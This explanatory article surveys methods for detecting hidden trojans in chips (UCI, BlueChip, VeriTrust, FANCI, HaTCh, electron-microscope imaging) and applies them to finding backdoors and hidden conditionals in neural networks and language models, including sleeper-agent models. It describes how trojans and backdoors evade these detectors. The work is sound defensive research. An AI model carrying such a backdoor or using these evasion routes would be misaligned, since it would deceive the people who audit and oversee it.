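1. List every pair of signals in which data flows from one, the source, to the other, the destination, either directly or through other signals.
2. Simulate the design on its ordinary verification tests.
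3. In every clock cycle, compare the two signals in each remaining pair and delete the pair if they differ. Where registers delay the data, compare the destination with the source's value from the right number of cycles earlier.
4. Flag the circuitry between the two signals of every pair that is left.

If a pair survives, a plain wire could have replaced everything between its two signals without changing the result of any test.

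The multiplexer circuit has eight such pairs. Good and Attack each feed X, Y and Out, which makes six pairs, such as (Good, X) with the source named first. X and Y each feed Out, which makes two more. The list leaves out the control bits, as the original version of UCI did. In a later article, Hicks and colleagues add the assumption that Good and Attack never carry the same value. The tests then have these effects:

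| Test | What the wires carry | Pairs deleted | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | X, Y and Out match Good | (Attack, X), (Attack, Y), (Attack, Out) | 5 |
| 01 | X and Out match Good, Y matches Attack | (Good, Y), (Y, Out) | 3 |
| 10 | Y and Out match Good, X matches Attack | (Good, X), (X, Out) | 1 |

Only the pair (Good, Out) remains. Out has matched Good in every test, so the switching logic between them has never affected the output. UCI flags exactly the circuitry that hides the attack, even though code coverage was complete.

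### BlueChip

UCI also flags harmless circuitry that the tests did not use. Removing it could make the chip fail on a rare but legitimate task, so Hicks and colleagues built BlueChip, which removes flagged circuits and uses software to make up for any mistakes.

For each flagged pair, BlueChip connects the source directly to the destination, so the rest of the chip receives the source's value instead of the suspicious logic's output. BlueChip still computes what that logic would have produced and compares it with the source. If the two differ, the chip was about to do something it never did in testing, and the hardware interrupts the program with an exception, the mechanism processors also use for errors such as division by zero. Software then reads the current instruction, works out its effects from the definition of the processor's instruction set, updates the registers and memory, and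 lets the program continue.

The emulation software runs on the altered processor, so it has to avoid the circuits that BlueChip removed. It computes an OR, for example, with XOR and NAND instructions. One trojan's trigger was a store of a particular value to memory. The first version of the software repeated the suspicious store, which caused the same exception again and left the processor in an endless loop. A later version could split such a store into single-byte stores. The emulator took about a week to write and came to 1,759 lines of code.

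Hicks and colleagues tested BlueChip on Leon3, an open-source processor, running Linux on a programmable chip. They planted three trojans. One gave an ordinary program the operating system's privileges after a certain sequence of instructions, and another let a program read and write any memory address. The third was the trigger of an attack that would hand control to hidden code. This table shows how many pairs UCI still flagged as the researchers added tests, with the trojan's own pairs in parentheses:

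| Trojan | Before testing | Leon3's own tests | Plus certification tests | Plus custom tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 3,046 (2) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |
| Memory access | 3,098 (54) | 110 (8) | 94 (8) | 46 (8) |
| Hidden code | 3,051 (8) | 103 (1) | 87 (1) | 39 (1) |

BlueChip prevented all three attacks, and the system recovered and kept running after two of them. In the third, the memory trojan ignored the signal that clears the processor's pipeline, so the exception kept recurring and the system made no progress.

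Each final list contained 38 harmless pairs. They caused an exception about every 200 milliseconds at worst, and ordinary programs still ran correctly. The software slowed these programs by 0.3% on average, and the extra hardware slowed them by about 1.4%. These are good results, but the researchers designed the trojans themselves and analyzed only the processor's core pipeline. Processors are also unusually well suited to this defense, because the software can use the instruction set's definition to determine what the removed circuitry should have done.

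### Why more tests can hide a trojan

The table also shows that tests remove some of a trojan's own pairs from the list. The memory trojan stayed on the list because eight of its 54 pairs remained, but a trojan that lost all its pairs would drop off it. *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011) describes malicious circuits that UCI does not flag.

They also noticed that a more thorough test suite makes UCI more likely to miss a given trojan. UCI deletes a pair as soon as its two signals differ, but they can differ without the trigger being present. Suppose UCI has one suspicious pair left, and some harmless input would make its signals differ. UCI flags the circuit until someone adds that input to the test suite. It then deletes the pair and clears the circuit, even though the trojan is still there. More tests also remove harmless pairs, so false positives fall while false negatives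 rise.

This does not happen with every trojan. In the multiplexer example, no harmless input makes Good and Out differ, so UCI would keep flagging the pair no matter how many harmless tests the designer added.

More tests are still useful, since any of them might set off the trigger and expose the trojan through a wrong result. Sturton and colleagues point out that an attacker has to avoid detection by both UCI and the tests themselves. But with a long trigger, more tests are far more likely to clear the trojan from UCI's list than to set it off. Suppose one random test in 1,000 makes the last suspicious pair differ harmlessly, and the trigger is a particular 64-bit pattern. After 10,000 tests, the chance that UCI has cleared the circuit is about 99.995%, while the chance that a test has hit the trigger is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. A defender could run UCI with fewer tests to keep more trojans on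 the list, but then someone would have to inspect far more harmless circuitry. With no tests, the Leon3 list had over 3,000 pairs.

### Looking for inputs that change nothing

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013), in *VeriTrust*, removed part of this weakness by checking inputs instead of pairs of signals. They reasoned that a typical trojan keeps the circuit's normal function and adds a malicious one, so it needs at least one extra input to switch between them. That input doesn't affect the result while the trigger is off.

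In the multiplexer example, Out depends on four inputs, Good, Attack, *c*₀ and *c*₁, so its truth table has 16 rows. Suppose tests have covered the 12 rows in which the control bits are not both 1. VeriTrust treats the other four rows as blank and checks whether they could be filled in so that some input becomes unnecessary. If each blank row gets the value of Good, Out equals Good in the whole table, and Attack, *c*₀ and *c*₁ have no effect. VeriTrust therefore reports Out as suspicious.

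Rearranging the gates does not help the attacker, because the truth table stays the same. Adding harmless tests does not help either, because a dedicated trigger input stays unnecessary until a test produces the malicious behavior, and the designer should then notice the wrong result.

A large circuit has too many rows to track one by one, so VeriTrust tracks groups of rows that a single logical term describes. It also checks only the chip's outputs and the values going into storage elements. Zhang and colleagues tested it with the 17 test programs that came with an open-source chip design, and it added about 35% to the simulation time.

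The researchers tested VeriTrust on 33 trojans, 24 in RTL code and nine in netlists. Some came from public collections and others from earlier papers, and the researchers had rewritten several to evade older methods. VeriTrust flagged all 33. UCI flagged 14 of the 24 in code and five of the nine in netlists. Line and branch coverage, which do not apply to netlists, each flagged 12 of the 24 in code.

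A perfect score does not mean that VeriTrust finds every trojan. It cannot detect one that alters the circuit's normal function using only ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues expect functional tests to catch those, which depends on the tests being thorough. It also misses trojans that are always on, such as extra gates that only slow the chip down. And if the tests leave part of the normal function untried, VeriTrust reports harmless inputs too. After all 17 programs, its list was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude. (FANCI, another method from 2013, looks for inputs that rarely matter without running any tests.)

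VeriTrust is hard to adapt to a language model because the model has no inputs reserved for the trigger. A planted phrase occupies the same token positions as ordinary text, and each of its words may matter in other prompts. Researchers instead tried to apply the simpler idea of coverage.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network because the same few lines of code multiply the weights whatever the input. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A test set covers a neuron if at least one input drives its output above a chosen threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a set of neurons *N*, neuron coverage is

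|{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

where out(*n*, *x*) is the neuron's output on input *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. In a small example with six neurons, an input that drives four of them above 0 and one above 0.75 covers 67% of the network at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one.

Pei and colleagues considered neuron coverage a much better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But high coverage can be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and reports that some unusual behavior was still undiscovered when coverage reached 100%.

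As in the multiplexer problem, a network can respond to a rare combination of features even if each neuron involved is often active by itself. A tester could try to cover combinations of neurons, but there are soon too many to test. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, each with four on-off combinations. Groups of three have about 92 billion combinations in all.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

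Incomplete coverage would still be useful if tests with higher coverage found more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using eight networks that classified images or steered a car. They used two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. They raised coverage by adding a term to each method that rewarded more varied neuron activity.

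By varying the settings, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, while 33 showed a negative one. In 44 of 64 results, higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. The researchers stress that they measured correlation, not causation. They do not call neuron coverage useless, but their evidence is against raising it for its own sake.

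*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier coverage-guided methods probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, not because their coverage was high. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided generator. Coverage increased, but the networks' quality did not improve with it. The generator was also less effective than an ordinary gradient-based attack.

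These studies all looked for mistakes caused by small changes to an input. None of them planted a backdoor and checked whether the neurons missed by the tests belonged to it, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden conditionals. A backdoor could in principle depend on a few neurons that ordinary inputs never activate, and those neurons would be easier to spot.

### Removing inactive neurons

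The *BadNets* team had found neurons that fired only for the trigger. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg based a defense on this finding in *Fine-Pruning* (2018). They ran a suspect network on clean data and measured the average activation of each neuron in a later layer, then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data began to fall.

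Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it, because the attacker can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, and pruning leaves those in place. UCI has a similar weakness, since it does not flag circuitry that was active in testing, even if the same circuitry also serves an attack.

The researchers therefore followed pruning with fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the neurons that clean inputs activate, including any that the backdoor shares. In some cases, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% while accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4%.

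These were image and speech networks from 2018, much smaller than today's language models. In later work, further training on good behavior failed to remove the conditionals planted in the sleeper-agent models, so the fine-tuning half of the method may not work as well on them.

Fine-pruning also has no equivalent of BlueChip's emulator, which uses the instruction set's definition to compute the correct result in software when BlueChip has removed a harmless circuit by mistake. A neural network has no such definition, so a defender who removes a neuron that recognizes, say, a rare traffic sign cannot restore the lost ability this way. If the clean data do not include that sign, the loss will not show up in the accuracy figures. The risk is probably greater with a language model, because it has many rarely used abilities and no test set exercises them all.

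### Coverage in language models

Most early work on neuron coverage used image networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage measures on language models as large as the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. In the main experiment, they started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and made small edits, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne". They sorted the edited texts into errors, where the edit changed the model's answer, and noise, where it did not. If coverage measures how well tests reveal faults, adding the errors should raise it much more than adding the noise.

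Across the coverage measures, the errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noise on average. One measure counts neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in the training data. In models that generate text one token at a time, the errors raised this measure by 22.1 points and the noise raised it by 21.6. Most of the increase came from adding new texts of any kind.

Coverage was better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by repeatedly editing a small sample of them. On classification tasks, ranking the sets by coverage gave the correct order of diversity in 26 of 33 cases. A developer could use coverage to notice that a large test set consists of many versions of the same few prompts.

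Coverage also helped a little in generating new tests. Random changes to words, tenses and phrasing produced 10,000 variants of existing texts, and 15.89% of the variants caused errors. Keeping the variants that raised simple neuron coverage and editing them further brought the share to 16.04%. Using three measures together raised it to 20.45% and took about four and a half minutes of computing. This approach may work less well for finding a hidden trigger, because a variant that contains half of the trigger might not activate anything new.

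A more elaborate measure, NLC, tracks how the neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out that NLC violates the basic requirements that adding tests should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter. Ren and colleagues found that adding one set of errors to Llama-2's original texts lowered NLC from 0.180 to 0.177. NLC depends on how spread out the neurons' outputs are, and extra texts that resemble the existing ones reduce the spread.

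For someone looking for a hidden conditional, the list of uncovered neurons matters more than the percentage. On the classification tasks, the original texts left about 3% of Llama-2's neurons uncovered at a threshold of 0.25 and about 63% at 0.75, so the length of the list depends heavily on the threshold the tester picks. UCI needs no threshold, because two digital signals are either equal or different. Even 3% would be a long list in a model of this size, and Ren and colleagues planted no triggers, so their results don't establish whether the list would include the neurons that implement a hidden conditional.

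They average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which makes the calculation manageable and reduces noise but could also hide a trigger. If a neuron's output is 1 on a single trigger token and 0 on the other 127 tokens, its average is below 0.01, so the neuron may seem inactive even though the text contains the trigger. A tester could record each neuron's highest output instead, but ordinary texts would then cover more neurons too, including some that a trigger uses.

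## Static analysis of inputs that rarely matter

UCI and VeriTrust rely on the tests someone ran on a circuit. An inspector can measure how often each wire can affect the others without running any tests, because the netlist alone determines this. In 2013 Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University presented a program that does so, called FANCI ("functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification").

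A vendor who hides a trojan in a core must still deliver roughly what the buyer ordered, so the malicious circuitry must have no effect nearly all the time. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues concede in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (2014) that some rarely used circuits are harmless, but they expect most malicious circuits to be rarely used.

### The control value

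The control value of an input is the fraction of input combinations on which flipping that input changes a given output. Take the function

*f* = *d*₁·*d*₂ + *t*₁·*t*₂·*d*₂

where a product means AND and a sum means OR. Suppose *d*₂ is a request to read protected memory and *d*₁ is the permission to do so. An honest circuit would compute *d*₁·*d*₂ and grant only permitted requests. The extra term grants any request when the trigger inputs *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both 1.

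The four inputs have 16 combinations. Flipping *t*₁ changes *f* only if *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 1 and *t*₂ = 1. This leaves *t*₁ itself free to be 0 or 1, so two of the 16 combinations qualify. The same count for every input gives:

| Input | Flipping it changes *f* when | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 1, *t*₂ = 1 | 2/16 |
| *t*₂ | *d*₁ = 0, *d*₂ = 1, *t*₁ = 1 | 2/16 |
| *d*₁ | *d*₂ = 1, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are not both 1 | 6/16 |
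| *d*₂ | *d*₁ = 1, or *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both 1 | 10/16 |

With *n* trigger inputs instead of two, each has a control value of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while the values for *d*₁ and *d*₂ approach one half. Each trigger input's control value is about 0.2% when there are eight and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ when there are 64.

Wide triggers are the hardest to hit with random tests but the easiest to find with this method, because an inspector with the netlist only has to notice that flipping a trigger input almost never changes the output.

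A complete truth table for 64 inputs is too long to compute, so FANCI evaluates a fixed number of randomly chosen rows. For each row, it computes the output with the input being tested set to 0 and then to 1, and it counts how often the two outputs differ. In a sample of 10,000 rows, changing *d*₁ would change the output about 5,000 times, while changing a trigger input would almost certainly never change it. The sample is too small to distinguish a control value of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻²⁰, but both are low enough to warrant inspection.

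FANCI repeats this for the output of every gate and combines the control values of all the inputs that feed it. Waksman and colleagues give the example of a trojan that starts after 2⁴⁰ clock cycles. A 40-bit counter feeds a comparator, which switches the output from the normal value to the attacker's. That output depends on 42 inputs, but the normal value determines it nearly every time, so the average control value is about 1/42, or 2.4%. The median is 2⁻⁴⁰, which reveals the trojan much more clearly. FANCI also measures how close a wire is to being constant, and the comparator's output is 1 for only one of the counter's 2⁴⁰ values.

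The inspector then has to choose a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.1% flags the memory trojan above if it has at least nine trigger inputs. It misses a version with eight, but random inputs would trigger that version about once in 256 tries, so ordinary tests have a good chance of finding it. Raising the cutoff catches shorter triggers but also flags more harmless circuitry. A circuit that checks whether two 32-bit addresses are equal gives each address bit a control value of 2⁻³¹, because flipping a bit matters only if the other 31 pairs of bits already match. A 30-input trigger in the memory example has the same value, so no cutoff can separate the two.

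### How FANCI fared

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) reports that FANCI detected all the trojans in Trust-Hub, a public collection of planted test cases. Those trojans were public before FANCI existed, so nobody had designed them to evade it.

A contest in 2013 gave attackers that chance. Research groups from several continents hid backdoors in chip designs of their own choosing. The defenders had never seen some of these designs, and some came without source code. Each design contained exactly one backdoor. An undetected backdoor scored five points if even thorough testing would miss it and one point if it was often active. The Columbia team had about three days to run FANCI on the designs and spent about an hour per design inspecting the results by hand.

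FANCI detected every backdoor that the contest classified as stealthy. One activated on a particular 66-bit code, which required a 66-input AND gate that was easy to spot. In another, the attacker supplied the code one bit at a time. A third weakened an encryption circuit through interlocking state machines, and the team needed much more manual work to locate it.

FANCI caught only a few of the frequently active backdoors. It missed one that the chip's reset signal turned on and another that was active during the falling half of every clock cycle, because neither had low control values. Waksman and colleagues conclude that a buyer should combine FANCI with ordinary tests, including tests of the reset and clock signals, which testers tend to neglect.

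The other weak point was heavy pipelining, in which a designer puts storage elements between the gates and spreads a calculation over many clock cycles. FANCI's prototype mostly did not look past a storage element, so it analyzed such a calculation only in fragments. One team combined pipelining with a trigger that fired fairly often, and FANCI did not easily detect the result. An engineer could see at a glance that something was wrong with the design, but finding the payload was hard.

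These are impressive results against people who knew the method. However, FANCI's developers did the analysis themselves, and every design contained a trojan, so the contest could not show how often an inspector would wrongly accuse an honest vendor. FANCI's running time grew roughly in proportion to code length, but some modules would still have taken more than the three days available. Haider and colleagues report that later trojan designs escaped FANCI.

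### HaTCh: a guarantee for a whole class

A perfect score on known trojans doesn't tell a buyer how many unknown ones a method would miss. Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection*, tried to answer that question with HaTCh, short for Hardware Trojan Catcher. They define a class of trojans mathematically and prove that HaTCh has a negligible chance of missing any member of it. Four parameters set the limits of the class:

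- *d* is the number of wires in the trigger signal, which connects the trigger to the payload. A trigger may wait for a 64-bit number and still have *d* = 1, if a single wire carries the signal once the number arrives.
- *t* is the largest number of clock cycles between the trigger signal and its effect on the output.
- α is the probability that the output is correct anyway when the trojan has been triggered.
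- *l* measures how far apart the trigger signal's wires are, in layers of logic.

Haider and colleagues explain α with a circuit that adds two bits. The trojan is triggered when the bits are equal, and its payload outputs the second bit instead of the sum bit. When both bits are 1, the trojan outputs 1, which is wrong because the sum bit should be 0. When both are 0, it outputs 0, which is correct. If the two cases are equally likely, α is 0.5.

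In lecture slides, van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *HaTCh*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the core on many test inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Reject the core if any output is wrong.
2. Keep a blacklist of every combination of values on up to *d* wires that has not yet occurred.
3. Stop when further tests no longer shorten the list.
4. Add circuitry to the core that raises an exception whenever a combination on the blacklist occurs.

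In the multiplexer circuit that defeated code coverage, both control bits varied during testing, so neither looked idle. But they were never both 1, and with *d* = 2 HaTCh would blacklist that combination.

HaTCh can miss a trojan if a test triggers it and the output happens to be correct, because the trigger signal is then removed from the blacklist. HaTCh therefore builds several blacklists from independent tests and merges them. A trojan escapes detection only if its trigger signal is removed from every list, which has a probability of at most αᵏ for *k* lists. With α = 0.5, 40 lists reduce this to about one in a trillion. With α = 0.99, the same assurance takes about 2,760 lists. Haider and colleagues note that a very high α is also inconvenient for the attacker, since the payload would rarely do anything.

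Raising *d* increases the work far more. The slides give a bound on the work that grows as (2*n*²)ᵈ, where *n* is the number of wires. For a core with 1,000 wires, that factor is two million for *d* = 1, four trillion for *d* = 2 and 8 × 10¹⁸ for *d* = 3. The locality limit *l* reduces the work by letting HaTCh ignore wires that are far apart. If each wire has only 20 others within range, the number of pairs to check falls from about 500,000 to 10,000.

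Van Dijk and colleagues report that HaTCh detected every trojan they tried, including designs that had escaped FANCI. The blacklists varied a lot in length. In one Trust-Hub circuit, 100 test patterns cut the list from 5,860 wires to one. In another, 1,215 of 5,474 wires were still on the list after 200,000 patterns. In *HaTCh*, an early version of the work, Haider, Jin and colleagues (2014) found that the extra circuitry added 0.02% to 7.63% to the chip's area, or up to 15.25% when adapted for designs with strict timing. But in every Trust-Hub trojan that fits the class, the trigger signal is a single wire, so those results do not test the resource-intensive part of the guarantee.

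The guarantee is that if the core contains a trojan in the class and someone triggers it, the added circuitry will almost certainly raise the alarm. This doesn't certify that the core is clean, and the buyer may never find out whether it contained a trojan. The guarantee is still valuable, but it depends on having tested the core with inputs that closely resemble those it will receive in use, which is one of several statistical assumptions in the slides.

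The class excludes many trojans, including those that are always active, those that leak data through a side channel, and those that a foundry adds later. The core's output must also depend only on its input, and the specification must predict that output exactly. Haider and colleagues excluded Trust-Hub's trojans in two small processors because a processor's specification leaves some freedom in the timing and order of its outputs.

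### Was HaTCh defeated?

Bhardwaj and Roy announced in 2017 that they had built a trojan HaTCh could not detect. It sits in an encryption core that sends random-looking filler when it has no message to encrypt, so that an eavesdropper cannot tell when real messages are being sent. The trojan hides the encryption key in the filler. It sends a bit sequence unchanged to signal a 0 in the key and inverted to signal a 1. A receiver who knows how the sequence is generated compares it with the core's output, 128 bits at a time. Almost no mismatches mean a 0, almost 128 mean a 1, and about 64 mean the core was sending a real message.

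Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2018), in *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"*, replied that this trojan has no trigger and is therefore outside the class. Bhardwaj and Roy (2018), in *Validating the Claim "Defeating HaTCh"*, answered that the absence of a message is its trigger. They argued that the whole encryption circuit forms the trigger, which makes *d* extremely large, so the trojan belongs to the class and still escapes HaTCh.

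In an update, Haider and colleagues accepted that one could see the trigger this way. They still excluded the trojan, but now because the core's specification allows random output and so does not predict exactly what the core will send. They also said that *d* is probably 1, since a single wire selects between encrypted messages and filler.

Haider and colleagues are right about their definition. If the specification predicted every bit of filler, a test would expose the trojan immediately. Bhardwaj and Roy's own argument also works against them, because each run of HaTCh covers trojans only up to a chosen *d*, and an extremely large *d* would be impractical. But neither side disputes that HaTCh would miss this trojan, so a buyer of the encryption core would still lose the key even though the proof is correct.

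### Influence in a neural network

A similar measure for neural networks is easy to write down. Let *M*(*x*) be a network's output on input *x*, and let *M*₋ⱼ(*x*) be its output when someone fixes neuron *j* at its average value. The influence of the neuron is then

*I*ⱼ = P[ distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*₋ⱼ(*x*) > ε ]

for an input *x* drawn from some distribution. An inspector could define the influence of a position in a prompt in the same way, by replacing the token there with a random one. As with VeriTrust, this would reveal little, because no position is reserved for the trigger.

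The definition requires choices that FANCI's users don't have to make. A control value weights all input combinations equally, and a digital output either changes or stays the same. Weighting all token strings equally would test a language model almost entirely on gibberish, so the inspector has to choose a distribution of realistic text. The neuron's influence then depends on that distribution and on ε, the smallest change that counts. The measurement is also no longer static, because the inspector has to run the network on many inputs.

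HaTCh's requirement is harder to meet, because its learning phase compares outputs with a specification that predicts the right answer exactly. A language model has no such specification, even if it always picks its most likely token and so gives the same answer every time.

### Rarely active neurons are normal

Even a good measure of influence may not help much, because evidence suggests that many harmless neurons score as low as malicious ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in language models as sparse, meaning that only a small share matter for any given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarizes Tigges and colleagues' main test, which used an open model that activates only some of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen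 experts, about 7.8%, and set the others to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai then allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%, although the number needed rose about twentyfold. As these models grow, an average neuron matters on a smaller share of tokens.

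A neuron can be idle nearly all the time for harmless reasons, since a language model has to handle obscure surnames, small languages and rarely used programming functions. Suppose a network has a million neurons, 1% of them have an influence below one in a million, and ten of those implement a hidden conditional. An inspector would have to check 10,000 neurons, of which 9,990 are harmless. At five minutes each, this would take more than 800 hours.

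Connections between parts of a network can be idle too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, cite an earlier analysis that broke the activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into interpretable features. Many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. Researchers suspect that many of these are "interference weights", side effects of packing many features into a smaller space. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

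A strong connection that ordinary text never activates, and that would do harm if activated, looks very much like a trojan. Someone had to add every gate in a chip, so an idle gate at least needs an explanation. Training, however, can leave idle connections in a network that nobody intended and that do nothing for the model.

### Whether neurons have one main job

The long list would be easier to inspect if an inspector could quickly tell what each neuron does. For years most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the mixtures.

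Several groups revisited that view in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. According to inneratom-ai, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

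Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, whose work on rare outputs was discussed earlier, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) provides related evidence from a fellowship program at Anthropic. It examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, so it isn't the mixture of concepts that its activations alone suggest. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated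 concepts at once.

This should help an inspector who already suspects a neuron. An inspector could also check what each rarely active neuron adds to the output, and look first at those that make, say, abusive text more likely. But a payload can be inconspicuous, since a neuron that makes a model leave out a security check might just add the next line of ordinary code.

The findings also concern what neurons usually do, whereas a hidden conditional is by definition unusual. A neuron can have one main function and a second that it performs once in a billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. This mode seems innocent, but it shows that rare second modes exist. A sample in which 1% of cases are mixed provides almost no evidence about events millions of times rarer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,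 2026) raises the related concern that interpretability results depend on the prompts researchers use.

A conditional may also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. If a hidden conditional works the same way, removing any one neuron might barely affect it, and each neuron could influence other text a normal amount, so that only the combination would be rare. This resembles a trojan with a large *d*, and there are far too many combinations to check.

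The companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models with planted backdoors and found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. An inspector who looks only for idle neurons could therefore miss the ones involved in a backdoor. The article also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to do so through mechanisms resembling backdoors, so even well-intentioned training may create a hidden conditional.

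Examining neurons helped auditors find hidden behavior in the finetuned models, in some cases from the weights alone. The auditing methods compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which had no backdoor, rather than relying on rarity.

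## Comparison with a trusted reference

Like Shone and Dunlap's auditors, a design house that trusts its own layout has a clean original to compare chips against. It can image a finished chip with an electron microscope and check every cell against the design file.

The inspector does not have to guess the trigger, because a trojan's gates are on the chip even if they are never activated. The trigger itself requires extra gates, which give the inspector more to find.

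### Photographing a chip from the back

The logic cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, underneath the wiring, so an inspector can reach them from below. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, used this procedure:

1. Mill silicon off the back of the chip and etch away more with a chemical until the cells are visible.
2. Photograph them with a scanning electron microscope in overlapping tiles, and stitch the tiles together.
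3. Line up the stitched image with the design file. Small stitching errors skewed the image into a slight trapezoid, so the researchers had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation.
4. Cut out each cell and label it with the type that the design file gives for that position.
5. Where the file shows a filler cell, which only takes up space, look for vias. These are vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots, and a filler cell has none.
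6. Where the file shows a working cell, compare it with another cell on the chip that has the same label. Flag it if the two look different.

To evaluate the method, the researchers needed chips that differed from their design files in known places. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so they altered the files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Thorben Moos had designed the chips during a doctorate. Moos changed ten cells in each file, and the other researchers searched for the changes without knowing where they were or what they looked like.

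On each chip, four changes imitated a working cell that someone had added in place of filler, and six imitated a swap of one working cell for another. (One of the conference slides reverses these two numbers, but the results table and the record of the published data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, agree on four and six.) That made 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers of nanometers for newer ones:

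| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False positives | Imaging | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were swaps on the 28 nm chip. They wrongly flagged 517 cells, about one in 6,600, and dust or debris on the samples caused 161 of these errors. An inspector of the 28 nm chip would have to recheck 367 cells instead of nearly 1.5 million, and seven of those cells would have real changes.

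This is a strong result for a search that used no knowledge of the trojans. Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method scales to large chips, but imaging time could become a problem. They photographed slightly under one square millimeter of the 28 nm chip. At the same speed, 100 square millimeters would take one microscope about five months.

### Cells that look alike

The researchers placed their changes at random, whereas a real attacker could choose cells that are hard to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out how much this matters. For each cell type, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then flagged a cell if another type's pattern fitted it better than the pattern of its labeled type.

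This found all 24 swaps, including the three the original analysis had missed. False positives fell to 30 on the 90 nm chip and 91 on the 28 nm chip, and there were 16 on the 40 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose to more than 5,000 because the program misidentified bright artifacts in the images as vias.

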